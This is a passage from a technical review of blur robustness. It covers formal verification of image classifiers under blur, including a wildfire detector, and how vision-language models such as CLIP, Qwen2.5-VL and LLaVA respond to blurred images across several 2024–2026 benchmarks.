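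Many of VeriDou's kernels are not blurs in the usual sense, because their weights need not add up to 1. In Duong and colleagues' example for motion between 0° and 45°, 11 weights can each take any value from 0 to 0.2. The picture turns black if all 11 are zero, and flat areas become 2.2 times as bright if all are 0.2. Ranges that include negative weights would also allow some sharpening. The limit on visible difference excludes the most extreme pictures, but the experiments do not separate errors caused by brightness from errors caused by blur.

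The set can also leave out ordinary blurs. Duong and colleagues prove that letting kernel entries vary freely within limits can reproduce every mixture of fixed kernels, but only if those limits are wide enough. In one of their experiments, entries could apparently change by only 0.1. That would exclude a full five-pixel motion blur, which lowers the centre weight from 1 to 0.2.

A stricter version of the test could set the centre weight to 1 minus the sum of the others. The layer would remain linear, and flat areas would keep their brightness. Preventing negative weights would take further linear constraints. Without such a test, the counterexamples are good evidence that proofs for a few fixed kernels do not extend to nearby distortions, but weaker evidence about how many nearby blurs are harmful.

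### A wildfire detector

*veriFIRE* (Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues, 2026) applied deterministic verification to an airborne wildfire detector from the defence company Elbit Systems. The network compares two 25×25-pixel infrared images of the same place and gives a score for the presence of a new fire. It reports a fire if the score exceeds a threshold.

A distant fire is smaller than one pixel, but the lens spreads its light over a patch of about 5×5 pixels. Manufacturing differences make the spread vary slightly between sensors. Refaeli and colleagues wanted to prove that the detector would report a fire for every combination of four quantities: the fire's horizontal and vertical position within the pixel, its intensity and the width of the blur.

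The manufacturer's formula for the blur was too complex for the verifier. As in GSmooth, the team trained a small network to imitate it, with errors smaller than the sensor's noise. They placed this network in front of the detector and added the network's 5×5 output patch to real background pictures. The proof therefore covers only the blur of the fire, as approximated by the small network.

| Result | Backgrounds | Share |
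|---|---|---|
| Proved | 548 | 27% |
| Counterexample | 212 | 11% |
| Undecided after four hours | 1,251 | 62% |

Proofs took 2.2 hours on average, and counterexamples took 44 seconds. The team also checked a simpler property for each of 2,011 backgrounds, which was whether making the fire up to twice as intense could lower the score below its starting value. This involves only one variable, and the verifier settled every case within five minutes, with 1,134 proofs and 877 counterexamples.

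The undecided cases show that even a small detector, with about 92,000 weights, can be hard to verify over four variables. Refaeli and colleagues examine the counterexamples to find which backgrounds cause failures, then add similar pictures to the training data.

### Median and bilateral filters

None of the methods described above has verified a median or bilateral filter over a continuous range of settings. A median filter's only setting is usually the window size, so trying every size is a complete proof. But the bilateral filter's two sigmas are continuous, so trying values one by one cannot cover them.

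Brückner and Lomuscio's layer should also work without change for a continuous fade from a photograph to its median-filtered or bilateral-filtered copy, although they tested only convolutions. With fixed filter settings, the copy of a given photograph is a fixed image, so the fade has the same straight-line formula as their blur.

Varying the range sigma is harder, because each pixel's filtered value then follows its own curve. In the earlier example of a speck of 190 among pixels of 100, the filtered value was 188.9 at a range sigma of 25, 134.8 at 50 and 118.4 at 75. A straight line between the first and last values would give 153.7 at 50, 19 steps too high. A verifier would need limits guaranteed to contain such a curve for every pixel. A Gaussian kernel's weights also follow curves as sigma changes, but all pixels share the same weights.

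If noise is added before the filter, a verifier must also account for how the filter changes that noise. A convolution applies a fixed weighted sum, but a median can switch from one pixel to another when the noise changes their order. A verifier can represent the median exactly as a series of comparisons, each similar to one of the network's own nonlinear steps. A common method needs 19 comparisons to find the median of nine values, or about 58,000 for a CIFAR-10 image, while the Oval21 networks have only 3,172 to 6,756 nonlinear steps in total. For the bilateral filter, the verifier would have to bound exponentials, products and a division.

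The voting certificate doesn't carry over directly to median or bilateral filters either, because two median filters in a row are not generally equivalent to one larger median filter, and repeated bilateral filters do not combine into one with different settings. An imitation network like GSmooth's might solve this problem for the bilateral filter, but Hao and colleagues did not try it.

Mziou-Sallami and Adjed designed their method for convolutions, but its limits also apply to median and bilateral filters, because the output of either filter always lies between the darkest and brightest pixels in the window. A successful proof would therefore cover both filters at every setting for that window size. In Brückner and Lomuscio's tests, however, the limits were too wide to prove anything.

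## Vision-language models shown blurred images

A vision-language model connects images with text, so a user can choose the labels after training. CLIP returns the label whose embedding is most similar to the image's. Other models answer in words. *Demystifying the Visual Quality Paradox in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xing, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes their usual design: an image encoder turns the picture into a series of embeddings, a projector converts these into the form a language model uses for words, and the language model writes the answer.

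CLIP assigns an image the label with the highest similarity score, so its prediction flips when blur gives another label the highest score. If blur lowers the score for "cat" from 0.29 to 0.25 and the score for "dog" from 0.27 to 0.26, the margin of "cat" over "dog" falls from 0.02 to −0.01 and the prediction changes to "dog". Flips also depend on which labels are supplied, since adding "lynx" may narrow the margin for every cat image.

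In a model that answers in words, a flip is a change in the answer's meaning, so going from "cat" to "a cat" doesn't count. With multiple-choice questions, testers rarely have to judge whether two answers mean the same thing. Testers also usually switch off the random word choice that many of these models use, because otherwise the answer could change between two runs on the same image.

### Image encoders and fine-tuning in CLIP

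Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024) examined 84 CLIP models in *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*, with either convolutional or vision transformer image encoders. Their blur results cover only the models trained on LAION, a collection of captioned images from the web. The blurred images come from ImageNet-3DCC, which takes distance from the camera into account, and show near focus, far focus and two kinds of camera movement.

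Tu and colleagues plotted accuracy on corrupted images against accuracy on clean ones, and the line rose more steeply for convolutional encoders than for transformers. The difference grew as the corruptions became more severe, particularly for fog and zoom blur, which imitates a camera moving towards the scene. They conclude that convolutional encoders withstand these corruptions better, whereas transformers usually did better among ordinary ImageNet classifiers.

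The advantage of one architecture over another can be very small. A base-size ConvNeXt and a base-size transformer, both trained on LAION's two-billion-image set, each averaged 64% accuracy over seven test sets. Over six corruptions at the highest severity, four of them blurs, the ConvNeXt averaged 35% and the transformer 34%. A transformer of the same design trained on a more carefully filtered set of two billion images reached 40%, though its accuracy on the seven test sets was also higher, at 70%.

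The evidence on whether fine-tuning makes CLIP more sensitive to blur is indirect. Standard fine-tuning on ImageNet lowered one CLIP model's shape bias, its preference for shape over texture, from 0.575 to 0.401, while fine-tuning that kept CLIP's method of matching images to text lowered it only to 0.561. The ResNet-50 that Geirhos and colleagues trained on paintings had a strong shape bias and still did worse than usual on blurred images, so the drop in CLIP's shape bias does not show that it became more sensitive to blur.

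### The same features, different ways of answering

How a model gives its answer can matter as much as its image encoder. *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (2026) compares a linear classifier that uses a model's image features with the same model's answers to questions. The table shows the accuracy of both on sharp images and under the strongest of three Gaussian blurs.

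| Model and images | Linear classifier | Multiple choice | True or false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, birds | 85.6% → 70.5% | 74.0% → 64.3% | 71.5% → 65.6% |
| InternVL3, birds | 69.4% → 40.0% | 61.2% → 55.5% | 62.5% → 61.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, aircraft | 62.1% → 55.1% | 94.8% → 80.8% | 89.6% → 61.7% |
| InternVL3, aircraft | 45.4% → 35.0% | 85.5% → 75.5% | 86.9% → 82.8% |

On birds, blur lowered the accuracy of InternVL3's linear classifier by 29 points but that of its true-or-false answers by less than one. The classifier's drop shows that blur damaged the image features. The true-or-false answers started only about 12 points above the 50% expected from guessing, so their accuracy could not fall far. Qwen2.5-VL's true-or-false answers on aircraft started at 89.6% and fell by 28 points, four times the fall of its linear classifier, so answering in words does not protect a model from blur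 in general.

### Glass and zoom blur do the most harm

Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, compared far more types of image change, applying 42 at three severities and seven others, such as mirroring, at a single setting. They tested 11 open models with 4 to 30 billion weights from the Qwen, InternVL, Molmo and Gemma families. The main results cover the nine that answered without first reasoning at length. They sampled 869 questions from MMBench, which mostly tests perception, and 532 from MMMU-Pro, which tests university-level reasoning about images.

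The table shows the average fall in MMBench accuracy, in percentage points, for two families. "Upsampling" is a resampling operation.

| Change | Qwen3-VL: low, middle, high | InternVL3.5: low, middle, high |
|---|---|---|
| Glass blur | 7.0, 5.6, 4.1 | 9.8, 8.3, 7.1 |
| Zoom blur | 0.6, 4.7, 10.9 | 1.6, 7.2, 13.4 |
| Upsampling | 2.3, 13.1, 28.7 | 3.8, 17.6, 30.6 |

At low severity, glass blur was the most harmful change for eight of the nine models on MMBench, and was the most harmful or tied for it for all nine on MMMU-Pro. At high severity, upsampling and elastic warping were the most harmful on MMBench, but zoom blur was among the five worst changes for eight models there and for all nine on MMMU-Pro. Motion blur was among the five worst only for three models on MMMU-Pro, and defocus blur only for one. Gaussian blur was not among the five worst for any model at low or high severity.

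Glass blur became less harmful as its nominal severity rose, which may be due to how the severities were set. Glass blur both shuffles and smooths pixels, but Saxena and colleagues list only sigma as changing, from 0.5 to 1.3 pixels. If the amount of shuffling stayed the same, the stronger smoothing would hide some of the damage it caused. Shuffling would then account for most of the harm, which fits the much weaker effect of plain Gaussian blur.

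More generally, Saxena and colleagues found that accuracy did not fall steadily as severity increased in 30% of cases on MMBench and 56% on MMMU-Pro. Those rates are probably too high, because they include even tiny reversals and most low-severity changes moved accuracy by a point or less. The reversal for glass blur is much larger and appears across model families.

The accuracy figures also understate how many answers changed. Low-severity glass blur turned 10.6% of Qwen3-VL-8B's answers from right to wrong but lowered its accuracy by only 8.2 points, so about 2.4% must have gone from wrong to right, and at least 13% changed in total.

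Xing and colleagues found that defocus and motion blur had larger effects when models had to read text in photographs. Qwen2.5-VL-3B's score fell from 77.9% to 54.2% under defocus blur and to 61.4% under motion blur. A deblurring network raised the motion-blur score to 70.3% but did not help with defocus. On some reasoning tests, blur slightly raised the scores of two older LLaVA models. LLaVA-1.5, for example, rose from 23.3% to 24.4% on mathematical questions under both blurs. Xing and colleagues suggest that damage to the picture may concentrate the model's attention on the relevant parts. A gain of one point could also be due to chance, especially if few of the model's answers depended on the picture.

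### A small test of compact models

*Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (Erol, 2026) found that mild Gaussian blur did little harm to the performance of two models, SmolVLM2-500M and a compressed Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The test used 100 images that both models had answered correctly. The blur kernel was 5×5 with a nominal sigma of 2, which truncation reduces to about 1.3.

| Model | Sharp | Blurred |
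|---|---|---|
| SmolVLM2-500M | 100% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, compressed to 4 bits per weight | 100% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 16 bits per weight | 97% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 16 bits per weight | 81% | 77% |

With 100 images, three failures are compatible with a true failure rate of about 1% to 8%, and zero failures are compatible with a rate of up to about 3%. The sample is large enough to rule out widespread failure on images like these, but too small to rank the models. Erol interprets the table as a sign that compression and smaller size make models more sensitive to blur, but the differences are too small to establish either effect.

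Choosing images that both models got right also favours easy ones, where margins are probably large. It excludes initially wrong answers, which may change more easily. The scoring was also lenient, because a caption counted as right if it shared one content word with the reference. The result does not contradict the larger losses in VLM-RobustBench, which used other kinds of blur and chose questions without regard to the models' answers.

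None of these studies tested a median or bilateral filter on a vision-language model. Reading text would be a good first test for the median filter, because it can erase thin lines such as the strokes of small letters.

### Answers that survive any blur

A low flip rate in a vision-language model may mean that its answers did not depend on the picture, whereas in a classifier that receives only an image it normally suggests robustness. Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, tested this with Gaussian kernels of 3, 5, 7, 11, 15, 31 and 61 pixels on twelve sets of questions. They report that object outlines were indistinguishable at 61 pixels. They counted an answer as unchanged only if it matched the original at every kernel size.

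On average across the twelve sets, 32% of Qwen2.5-VL-3B's answers stayed the same throughout, as did 29% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's and 48% of LLaVA-7B's. On RePOPE, which asks whether an object is present, about half the answers stayed the same. Overall accuracy fell from 92.7% to 56.8%, but 93.3% of the unchanged answers were correct.

That last figure is the accuracy on sharp images for the questions whose answers blurring didn't change, since an unchanged answer is right exactly when the original was. Suppose a model gets 93 of 100 yes-or-no questions right on sharp images, answering "yes" to half and "no" to half, and then answers "no" to everything once the images are unreadable. Half its answers don't change, and about 93% of those are right. This is close to the RePOPE pattern, yet the model may have properly detected every missing object in the sharp images.

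Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a model can also be justified in keeping its answer when enough of the picture survives. This is more likely with large photographs, where a 61-pixel kernel covers a smaller share of the image. In other cases, the model may answer from general knowledge. When asked what some cows were eating, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered "hay" at every blur level instead of the correct answer, "grains", and increasingly justified this by what cows usually eat.

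Editing a sharp picture tests more directly whether a model's answer depends on the picture. Zhou and colleagues used 197 pairs of pictures in which an edit changed the correct count, for example by giving an ostrich a third leg. Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered correctly on 138 of the ordinary pictures but on only 6 of the edited ones. In 131 of those 138 cases, its answer stayed the same after the edit. The network often encoded the correct count without using it in its answer. In about half of the cases where the final answer was the familiar count, a small classifier reading an intermediate layer gave the correct count a probability above 50%.

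Accuracy without the picture is a useful baseline for judging the effect of blur. The next table covers all 42,078 questions. Its last column divides the accuracy lost to the strongest blur by the accuracy gained by showing the picture, a measure that Saxena and colleagues also use.

| Model | Sharp image | Strongest blur | No image | Same answer under strongest blur | Share of image's benefit lost |
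|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 65.0% | 37.2% | 34.8% | 46.9% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 68.1% | 34.1% | 37.8% | 42.6% | 112% |
| LLaVA-7B | 54.7% | 34.8% | 34.2% | 53.5% | 97% |

LLaVA-7B had the lowest flip rate and lost the fewest points of accuracy under blur, but it did about as well with no picture as with a blurred one. It lost fewer points because sharp pictures had added only 20.5 points to its accuracy, compared with about 30 for the other two models. Qwen2.5-VL-7B did worse with a heavily blurred picture than with none.

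In VLM-RobustBench, low-severity glass blur lowered accuracy by 8.1 points on MMBench and 5.5 on MMMU-Pro. Pictures had added 46.7 points to accuracy on MMBench but only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro, so the smaller drop on MMMU-Pro was nearly half of the pictures' benefit, compared with about 17% on MMBench. A low flip rate is therefore evidence of robustness only if the answers change when the picture is missing or when an edit makes a different answer correct.

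Evidence on proprietary models is thinner. Rehman and Shafique (2026), in *BRUCE*, include GPT-4.1, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 in tests on chemistry and mathematics questions, with Gaussian blur as one of four kinds of damage. Across all the damage, they found that high accuracy on clean images did not reliably predict robustness. Their score combines the loss of accuracy with other signs of failure, including a fall in the variety of answers:

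loss of variety = 1 − (entropy of answers on damaged images / entropy on clean images)

Entropy is highest when a model gives every possible answer equally often and zero when it always gives the same one. In the yes-or-no example, the answers go from an even split to all "no", so the loss of variety is 1, the maximum. A model that never used the pictures would give the same answers before and after the blur, so it would score 0, as would a perfectly robust model.
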